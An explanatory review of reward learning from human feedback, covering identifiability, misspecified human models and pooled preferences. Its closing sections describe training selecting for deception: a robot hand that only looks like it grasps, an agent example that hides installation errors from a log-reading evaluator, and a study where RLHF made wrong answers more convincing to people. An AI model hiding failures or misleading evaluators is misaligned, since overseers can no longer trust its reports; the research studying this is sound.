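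The extra information in noisy choices depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If people slip 10 per cent of the time however much the options differ in reward, the frequencies don't reveal the size of the difference. If the noise follows a bell curve, the frequencies are still informative, but a learner that assumes the Boltzmann formula will infer the wrong sizes. Suppose people get one comparison right 73.1 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. The difference in reward in the second comparison is about seven times as large as in the first under the Boltzmann formula, but about five times as large with bell-curve noise.

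Identifying the reward can also take an impractical amount of data. In the original hallway, a resident with a rug penalty of 5 and a β of 1 would cross the rug on 27 per cent of trips. With the true penalty of 15, the routes differ by 11 points and the resident would cross about once in 60,000 trips, or once every sixteen years at ten trips a day. With a penalty of 500, they would effectively never cross. The learner could therefore quickly distinguish 5 from 15, but in practice it could never distinguish 15 from 500, although the theory counts both as identifiable.

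### Comparisons against demonstrations

Larian and colleagues proved in July 2026 that, with unlimited and error-free feedback, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or stops do. This seems to conflict with a 2020 observation by Jeon and colleagues that fewer rewards fit one demonstration than one comparison.

Jeon and colleagues contrast a comparison with a demonstration, using an example with a robot, a rug and a goal. Both trajectories in the comparison reach the goal, so the answer eliminates rewards that favour going on the rug but gives no information about the goal. The demonstration eliminates those rewards too, along with rewards under which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have stopped short of it. It also eliminates rewards under which dirtying the rug is good, because the person could have grazed it.

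The two findings are compatible. One demonstration places many constraints on the reward, but each one only compares the chosen path with another path from the same start, so no number of optimal demonstrations will show how people rank two bad paths. Unlimited comparisons show that ranking as well as everything the demonstrations would have shown.

The proof rests mainly on the fact that some comparison could place any constraint on the reward that a demonstration, correction or stop does, so comparisons cannot do worse. To show that comparisons do strictly better, Larian and colleagues have to assume that at least one comparison adds something new. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of steps on a rug.

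The proof does not show how many comparisons it takes to catch up with demonstrations. Larian and colleagues tested this in one small grid world with two features. They drew between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback at random and measured the share of possible rewards that still fitted. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every amount of feedback. Comparisons left a much larger share at first but came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 pieces, while corrections and stops levelled off at larger shares. The paper describes a crossover, but its curves do not cross within this range.

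Comparisons did overtake demonstrations in an earlier simulation by Jeon and colleagues, which allowed only ten queries. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards quickly and then stalled, while comparisons took longer but eventually narrowed them further. The most likely reason for the difference is that Jeon and colleagues' algorithm picked each query to eliminate as many rewards as possible. Larian and colleagues drew theirs at random, and two random trajectories often don't differ in any way that matters.

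The proof also assumes that actions have no random effects. Larian and colleagues model a demonstration as a trajectory that is at least as good as every other trajectory from the same start, which makes sense only if people control the result. If a resident takes the 70 per cent shortcut past the rug, they show that they would rather risk the mud than go slowly. Even a noiseless ranking of the three results could not show this preference. So when actions have uncertain results, optimal demonstrations can contain information that noiseless comparisons lack, and comparisons do not always leave less ambiguity about the reward.

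### When the environment or the discounting changes

One reason to learn a reward instead of copying what people do is that the reward should still apply when circumstances change. Skalse and Abate prove that many data types cannot guarantee this. If the data cannot reveal redistribution, and the probabilities of an action's results change anywhere, then optimizing some reward that fits the old data perfectly will produce the wrong policy in the new environment. This result applies to both optimal and noisy demonstrations.

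Even a small change in the probabilities can greatly change the average reward. Suppose the odds of left and right on the polished floor change from 50:50 to 51:49. Rewards of 1,001 for left and −999 for right average 1 at the old odds and 21 at the new ones. Swapping the two rewards keeps the average at 1 at the old odds but makes it −19 at the new ones. Larger rewards can give any average at the new odds while still averaging 1 at the old ones.

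Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They show that after any change in the probabilities, every group of indistinguishable rewards contains pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

Their example is a slippery grid, where a robot that tries to go right ends up one square to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for every move to the right, straight or diagonal. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for going diagonally right, which also averages 1. With the signs reversed for moves to the left, the two rewards are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. If someone removes the slipperiness, so that the robot always goes straight, the robot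 should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

Discounting causes a similar problem, because potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor the demonstrator used. Suppose a reward adds 90 for entering the hallway and subtracts 100 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel. At 0.8 the detour through the hallway gains 10, and at 0.99 it loses 9. A robot that discounts the future more or less than the people it learned from could therefore go wrong, and larger numbers again make the error arbitrarily large.

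These are worst cases, and the rewards that cause them are often far-fetched. Hardly anyone values a skid to the left at 1,001 and a skid to the right at −999. A learner that prefers simple rewards would choose (1, 1), and Skalse and Abate accept that this may work well if the true reward is probably simple. But the guarantee then comes from assuming simplicity, since the demonstrations fit both rewards equally well.

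Designers could also rule out redistribution by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, not on the resulting state. This does not fully solve the problem, because potential shaping then uses the average potential of the possible resulting states. That average depends on their probabilities, so the shaping no longer cancels out when those probabilities change.

Noisy comparisons are more informative where actions have several possible results, because people can judge each result separately. But they give no information about transitions that were impossible in the training environment. If that environment was deterministic, each action had only one possible result, so the comparisons leave the rewards for all other results undetermined. Skalse and Abate's theorem then applies to comparisons too.

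### Combining data types and environments

Skalse and colleagues show that when neither of two data types is at least as informative as the other, having both always narrows down the reward further than having either one alone. For example, Q-values reveal potential shaping but not redistribution, while the total rewards of whole trajectories reveal redistribution but not potential shaping whose potential is zero in the initial states.

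Within a single environment, most data types have similar gaps in what they reveal about the reward. With unlimited data, adding noisy demonstrations to noisy comparisons of whole trajectories would reveal nothing new, because the demonstrations have all the same gaps as the comparisons.

Combining data types is more useful when data is scarce. In their ten-query simulation, Jeon and colleagues also tested an algorithm that could use either a demonstration or a comparison for each query. It left fewer possible rewards than demonstrations alone and needed fewer queries than comparisons alone. Demonstrations worked best at first, when the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments.

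They also describe an example in which a robot arm has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. The example starts with a hand-written reward that works well in two training environments. Many other rewards produce the same behaviour there but different behaviour in two new environments, sometimes bringing the arm too close to the person. One improved trajectory and one comparison rule out enough of these rewards that the rest all produce the right behaviour in all four environments.

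Using several environments helps for a different reason. Larian and colleagues prove that if a second environment lets people contrast features they cannot contrast in the first, even unlimited feedback from the first alone cannot rule out some wrong reward. For instance, a home without rugs can provide no information about rugs. They also found that the range of rewards that fitted all the optimal demonstrations in a layout varied greatly across 200 small grid layouts. In one pair of layouts, teaching in one was enough for both, but teaching in the other was not.

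Some data types also need more environments than others. Larian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks layouts until the chosen ones supply every constraint available from the training set. In a world with lava, it needed an average of 5.5 layouts with demonstrations and 12 with stops. A stop only compares continuing along a path with standing still on it, so it gives information only about features of that path.

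### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Designers often cannot collect more feedback, so they usually pick one reward that fits the data they have and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that there is no reason to prefer this reward to the others that fit, and that the designers get no estimate of how bad the outcome could be. They also criticise the test used by Skalse and colleagues because it treats a data type as insufficient even when the resulting loss would be tiny.

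Their alternative is to choose the output x that solves

min over x of [ max over r of L(r, x) ]

where r ranges over all the rewards that fit the data, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The smallest worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data is for the task, so designers can check whether it is tolerable before they deploy anything.

Suppose the robot knows only that the rug penalty is between 4 and 500, and it chooses the route with the smaller worst-case loss compared with the better route. In the flat with ten extra steps, going round could lose at most 6 points and crossing 490, so the robot should go round, which is right for the true penalty of 15. In the home with thirty extra steps, going round could lose 26 and crossing 470, so it should again go round, but this loses 15 points because crossing was better. The designers assumed the upper limit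 of 500 rather than learning it from the data. If they had assumed 40, crossing in the second home could have lost only 10, and the robot would have crossed.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on a simulated person, Alice, who assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The learner had to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. The learner had feedback from one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Among the rewards that fitted this feedback, the answer ranged from −0.62 to 1.02.

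The method picks the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, half the worst-case error of 1.64 for an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback. This reduction is useful, but the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback do not determine which policy Alice prefers.

The paper's algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another, although Lazzati and Metelli outline extensions. It also treats each comparison as a hard constraint, so one wrong answer from Alice may rule out the true reward, and the worst-case guarantee would then not cover it.

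## When the assumed model of the human is wrong

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm assumes that Alice never makes mistakes. The Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes, but only ones that become rarer as more is at stake. People also err in consistent directions, such as overrating what comes soon, sticking to habits, and misjudging how a machine will move. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the learner's model of people and how they really behave, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it.

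Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that replacing the assumed human model with one learned from behaviour, alongside the reward function, cannot work without further assumptions.

### Separating what people want from how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things. One is a reward function R. The other is a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy, and which therefore contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy π (pi):

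p(R) = π

Suppose the learner already knows the human's policy π perfectly, which makes its task as easy as possible. It must then infer a planner and a reward function that together produce π. Any reward function fits, because there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Without some assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore places no restriction on the reward.

Several pairs fit a resident who goes round the rug:

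| Planner | Reward | What a robot optimising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, with some lapses | Reach the door soon and keep the rug clean | Go round the rug |
| Indifferent: outputs π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the resident does, 0 for anything else | Copy the resident, mistakes included |
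| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the resident does, 0 for anything else | Anything the resident would not do |
| The sensible planner, aiming for the opposite | The reward in the first row with its signs reversed | Soil the rug and stay away from the door |

Observing the resident in more homes reduces the kinds of ambiguity in the previous section, but it does not help here. Behaviour across many homes is a longer policy, and all of these pairs can be rebuilt from it.

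### Why simplicity does not settle it

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can obtain π by running the planner on the reward, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself.
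2. Very little code is also enough to build the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs from π. "Give 1 for whatever π does" is about one line. These pairs are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. The sensible pair contains information that π does not, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is.
4. A learner that prefers short programs will therefore choose one of the degenerate pairs over the sensible one.

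Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes hardly any code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

The first two steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could design a strange language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the third step without proving it. One of their examples is anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changes how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds. These details and disagreements make a short formula for human error seem unlikely.

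A natural objection is that people infer what others want from their behaviour all the time. Someone who sees a friend run for a train and miss it concludes that the friend was late, not that the friend wanted to miss it, and other onlookers would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and think that a few might be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

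The Boltzmann model already contains one such assumption, which is that β is positive. The formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward, and

β · r = (−β) · (−r)

A resident with a β of 1 who values going round at −1 and crossing at −2 goes round 73 per cent of the time. So does a resident with a β of −1 who values going round at +1 and crossing at +2. Designers cannot tell these two residents apart from data alone, so they assume that people tend to choose what they want, which is a reasonable belief about human psychology.

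Researchers have tried adding more psychology to human models. Skalse and Abate describe some models that include risk aversion and others that include hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Other researchers have tried to learn the human model and the reward in separate steps, but ran into serious practical problems. Skalse and Abate expect that some error will always remain, except perhaps in very narrow settings, so it matters how accurate a human model has to be.

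### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for demonstrations, again with unlimited data. In their setup, people act by one rule, but the learner assumes another and picks a reward that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed rule. They asked whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

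The *optimality model*, which assumes that people only take optimal actions, is not robust to any misspecification. If the resident habitually clips the corner of the rug, a learner using this model concludes that clipping the corner is best.

The Boltzmann model does better because it recovers the full order of policies if only its β is wrong. Suppose going round is 1 point better than crossing and the resident's β is 3, so that they go round 95 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 1 will infer a difference of 3 points. It will also triple every other difference, so the order of the policies stays the same.

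This result applies to one kind of data with the same β in every state. If the resident's β is 3 in the hallway and 1 in the kitchen, the learner will overrate what happens in the hallway relative to the kitchen. Later experiments show that a wrong β also matters when the learner combines several types of data.

If designers need only the best policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more. People have to take every action at least occasionally and, in each state, take the best actions most often. Someone who slips 10 per cent of the time, whatever the stakes, meets this condition. With two actions and an assumed β of 1, the learner infers that the better action is always ahead by 2.2 points, because that is the difference at which people who follow the Boltzmann formula slip 10 per cent of the time. The true difference might be 1 in one place and 11 in another, so a robot that has to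 choose between two bad routes may choose the worse one, although a robot that can find the best route will still take it.

The resident who habitually clips the rug fails even this weaker condition, because their most frequent action there is a mistake. The Boltzmann model is therefore fairly safe to use when people make random errors of many kinds, but not when a habit or bias makes the wrong action the usual one.

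### Errors about dynamics and discounting

The learner also has to make assumptions about how people expect the world to respond to their actions (the *dynamics*) and how heavily they discount the future. In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either assumption can produce a learned reward whose best policies differ from those of the true reward. They expected small errors to have small effects, but their test could not measure this because it only classed two rewards as equivalent or not.

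*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) repeats the analysis with the 0-to-1 distance measure from the previous section. It finds that with any error in the dynamics or the discount factor, however small, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards.

Suppose a resident can go straight to the door, which is worth 0, or take one more step and go through the hallway. The resident has a discount factor of 0.9 and a β of 1. They choose the hallway 73 per cent of the time, so the hallway is better by 1 point. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89. A reward of 891 for entering the hallway and −1,000 for leaving it then fits the data perfectly, because 891 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 1. But at the resident's real discount factor, the hallway is worth 891 − 900 = −9.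 A robot that plans with this reward and the correct discount factor will avoid the route the resident prefers.

Designers are unlikely to get the discount factor exactly right, since published estimates for people vary widely. But the example depends on large rewards that almost cancel out, like the worst cases in the previous section. Skalse and Abate accept that designers might avoid the problem by ruling out such reward functions from the start, provided the true one is not among them.

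The same paper shows that small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. With a β of 1, a resident who values going round over crossing by 0.01 goes round 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference does so 49.75 per cent of the time, so a tiny error in the human model could reverse the inferred preference. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores how strong preferences are, and a nearly indifferent resident loses almost nothing if the robot takes the wrong route. In theory, the problem remains even if all candidate rewards are required to be large, because a reward can consist mostly of large amounts that cancel out and leave only a tiny preference.

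### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it begins with a negative result. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a lever, it shows that for any set of demonstrations, an arbitrarily small human bias can be constructed that makes the inferred reward badly wrong.

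In the simplest example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter θ determines whether they prefer low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The learner sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person greatly overrates a tiny range of numbers around 1. Because the range is so narrow, their overall behaviour barely differs from what the assumed model predicts, but the one observed choice falls inside it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the particular actions in the data.

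They then give a condition under which the error stays proportionate. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. If the condition holds,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

D is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far people's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, averaged over the states that people visit. The condition, *strong log-concavity*, requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. This rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises and then more attractive again, which can happen even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-square grid where moving up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

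They also derive limits on D for errors about dynamics and discounting. These limits shrink in proportion to the error, but they can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the formula guarantees only that D is below about 7.3. The divergence of someone who always takes the same action from someone who picks among the four at random is only 1.4. So better human models eventually lead to better rewards, but the result doesn't establish that today's models are good enough.

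The experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated either the chance of slipping or the value of later rewards, and the learner had to infer how much they valued a goal. Small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value.

Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location from a policy trained to imitate these players. Its initial model of the player was a near-perfect pilot, and its estimate of the location improved as the researchers moved this model closer to the imitated behaviour.

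These results do not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best. Their log-concavity condition also excludes potential shaping, since a reward and its shaped versions give each action the same probability, and the curve would be flat between them. Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend on this kind of ambiguity. The reward in each experiment had only one unknown number, so large rewards could not cancel out. A neural network that scores whole conversations has many more unknown numbers, so it is hard to know whether the hopeful result applies to it.

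Bias does less damage when the learner knows about it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann choices. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The Boltzmann learner assumes the person considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller.

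### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about the choice set. If it does not know that a chair blocked the way across the rug, it takes the detour as evidence that the resident minds the mud. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which the person overlooks an option rather than being physically blocked from it. A shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them, although a cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

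The mistake about the chair does harm if the resident would have crossed had the chair not been there, because the learner has then moved away from the truth. If they would have gone round anyway, the learner's conclusion happens to be true, though unjustified.

The worst errors occur when the robot both misses options the human has and assumes options the human lacks. Suppose a locked door closes off the way round a rug, so the resident can only cross it, either straight or diagonally. They don't want mud on the rug, so they cross straight, which soils it less. The robot's model leaves out both the locked door and the diagonal route. In that model, the resident could have gone round but chose the route that soils the rug most.

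Under the earlier hypothesis A, the resident minds the mud, so going round is worth −1, crossing straight −2 and crossing diagonally −3. Under B, the resident does not mind the mud, so both ways of crossing are worth 0 and going round is still worth −1. With a β of 1, a learner that models the real options raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.59, while the mistaken learner lowers it to 0.27.

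Freedman and colleagues used simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava to test five kinds of mismatch between the options the human had and the options the robot assumed the human had. They measured the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the real options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the robot's best route often stayed the same. The average loss was 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, when each set had options the other lacked and only the robot's assumed set contained the best one. For the other four kinds, the average loss was at most 0.23.

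Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. This makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely, and it helped slightly, on average, when the best option was available to the person. It is weak advice for the shopper, who never noticed the best option. They also propose that robots check with people when a choice seems implausible. If someone does something outside the robot's assumed choice set, that set is wrong, and the robot can fall back on cautious behaviour.

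### Comparisons pooled from people with different aims

In a comparison, the learner knows which options the person saw, but it may not know who answered or what they were trying to achieve. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*. It covers anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as their identity, their income or the instructions they received. (The next section deals with people who lack information themselves.)

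Companies typically pool comparisons from many people and fit one Bradley–Terry model to them, as if everyone had the same reward function. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair shown equally often, the learned reward ranks options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons each option wins against the others.

Suppose five residents compare recordings of three routes: across the rug, around it, and a long way through the living room. Three are usually in a hurry and rank the routes, from best to worst, as across, around, long. The two who clean the house rank them as around, long, across.

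| Route | Wins against the other routes | Average share won |
|---|---|---|
| Across | 3 of 5 against round, 3 of 5 against long | 0.6 |
| Round | 2 of 5 against across, 5 of 5 against long | 0.7 |
| Long | 2 of 5 against across, 0 of 5 against round | 0.2 |

Going round gets the highest learned reward, although a majority prefers crossing to either alternative. If nobody had recorded the long way, crossing would have won by three votes to two. So the winner depends on whether the recordings include a route that nobody ranks first.

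The residents in a hurry can also get the outcome they want by misreporting their preferences. If they pretend to prefer the long way to going round, the share for going round falls to 0.4, the share for the long way rises to 0.5, and crossing wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who give feedback to a chatbot have the same kind of incentive.

Pooling also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot used mostly by students from high-income families, who slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer the other content by 1 point, and 20 per cent prefer the grant information by 10. The average benefit of the grant information is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but it loses 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the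 trained chatbot provides less of it. If users had given numerical scores on a common scale, ordinary regression would have recovered the average and favoured the grant information, but it is difficult to get people to use a common scale.

Their method estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range can reveal disagreement. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others how harmless. The method detected the conflict between these aims without knowing which raters had which instructions. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get round a chatbot's safety training. This works well when caution is the right response to disagreement. In the admissions example, the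 same penalty could count against the grant information, because users disagree about it.

### People who are still learning what they prefer

The human models so far assume that a person follows the same rule throughout. But someone new to a streaming service may watch many kinds of films before discovering that they like thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer when a person like this learns from the rewards they receive and the observer sees only their actions.

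They first assume only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that the average reward the person loses per choice through mistakes shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then do well by predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one. When the person faces the same choice repeatedly, this strategy's total loss exceeds the person's by at most a small constant.

But no method can guarantee learning how much better the best option is. A resident who goes round the rug from the first day has no regret, and their behaviour reveals as little about the size of the mud penalty as optimal demonstrations do.

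The observer can learn more if the person makes Boltzmann choices based on their current estimates, and these estimates approach the true values quickly enough. It can then calculate the rewards from how often the person takes each action, as long as it knows β and has a fixed reference point for the rewards. The person's early mistakes affect the result less as the observer sees more choices. Suppose a resident crosses the rug on their first 20 trips, before they notice the stains, and then goes round it 95 per cent of the time. With a β of 1, the true difference in reward between the routes is 2.9 points. The observer would estimate it at about 1.2 after 100 trips and 2.6 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way, but they leave open whether similar guarantees hold for predicting the person's choice probabilities or best actions.

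Hong and colleagues also simulated demonstrators who were still learning, using Lunar Lander pilots at different stages of training. The algorithm inferred the landing pad's location more accurately as the pilots' behavior became more like that of the skilled pilot it assumed. A designer who knows that people are new to a task could therefore give their early demonstrations less weight. That would be harder with film choices, because an observer who sees someone try a western cannot tell whether they already like westerns or are finding out if they do.

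## When people judge what they cannot fully see

People who are honest, careful and clear about what they want can still teach a machine the wrong reward, because they judge the behaviour they believe took place. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case. People compared video clips of a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp an object. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

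If a clip looks like a success because the hand blocks the view, people prefer it, and training makes such clips more common. This did not require any plan to deceive. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, but a fix like this works only after somebody has noticed the problem.

### How appearances become the learned reward

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a general model. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s) of the trajectory s, such as a video or a log file. Several trajectories may produce the same observation, so the evaluator has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability they give to each trajectory s′ that could have produced it. They then compare options by the Boltzmann formula, using the average reward under this belief.

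A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will not infer the true total reward G. With unlimited comparisons, and if each trajectory always produces the same observation, it infers (up to a constant)

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over all trajectories s′. G_obs measures how good a trajectory looks. Averaging over everything a policy π does gives

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

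J is the policy's true average reward, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the average amounts by which the evaluator overrates and underrates its trajectories. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls J_obs − J the *evaluation error* and applies it to AI agents whose work people don't have time to check fully.

Suppose training finds the policy that looks best to people, but another policy is actually better. The trained policy then has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the higher E⁺ *deceptive inflation*, where the policy makes people overrate it more. They call the lower E⁻ *overjustification*, where the policy gives up real reward so that people underrate it less. Direct preference optimisation doesn't avoid either problem.

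### A hidden error message

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent gains 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, or 6 if it hides the failure by suppressing the error message.

If the agent hides a failure, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. Suppose the evaluator thinks these two explanations are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the evaluator values this log at their average, −2. A visible failure looks worse, at 1 − 5 = −4.

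If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that logs its errors earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average. An agent that hides them earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but appears to the evaluator to earn 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training therefore selects the agent that hides its errors. Logging errors would look better only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log concealed a failure.

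More suspicion is not always the answer. Suppose instead that CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure:

| Policy | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
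| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping there now looks like a cover-up. Training therefore selects an agent that shows overjustification, losing 3.5 points by attempting an installation that will probably fail, with the error in full view.

In a second example, the wasteful display is a verbose log. The agent has installed Python and can add the NumPy package. A normal installation logs only errors, while a verbose one also logs success, in a long message the evaluator would rather not read. Compared with stopping after Python, a normal success is worth 5, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1. With even odds of success, normal installation is worth 2 on average and verbose installation 1.5. But if the evaluator thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that a silent log means success, a normal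 success looks worth 0.5, and training selects the verbose version. If the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that silence means success, training selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy, because its silent log still earns most of the credit for a success.

Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would make no error on average, because they would know how often a task has failed when its log shows no failure. Real evaluators would have to keep revising their estimate of that rate as training changes the policy.

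### When modelling the evaluator's view helps

The obvious fix is to tell the learner what the evaluator could see and what they would have believed, and this works in the NumPy example. The evaluator can confuse only the logs from a normal success and from stopping after Python. The learner can work out the value of stopping from other trajectories, whose logs are unambiguous. If the evaluator rates a silent log 0.5 points above the true value of stopping, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it came from a success, then success must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 points more than stopping. In the experiments, a learner with the correct model of the evaluator chose normal installation whether the evaluator was trusting or suspicious.

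In the CUDA example, a learner can go wrong even with a perfect model of the evaluator. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, values of 10 and 10 fit the data, but so do −10 for success with normal logging and 30 for success with errors suppressed. A learner that settles on the second pair will hide errors. In the first case in the table, the learner with the correct model did hide errors. In the second, it correctly stopped after installing the drivers, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck because the data left the same ambiguity.

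The repair is therefore reliable only if every change to the true reward would change at least one apparent value. When that condition holds, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. Someone still has to specify those beliefs, which is difficult because people don't have beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling beliefs about a few features instead, such as whether the robot hand has grasped the ball. This generally leaves some ambiguity too.

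### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces this effect with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

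The training signals stood in for human approval. For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests.

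The team then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, they judged answers that the models gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
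|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

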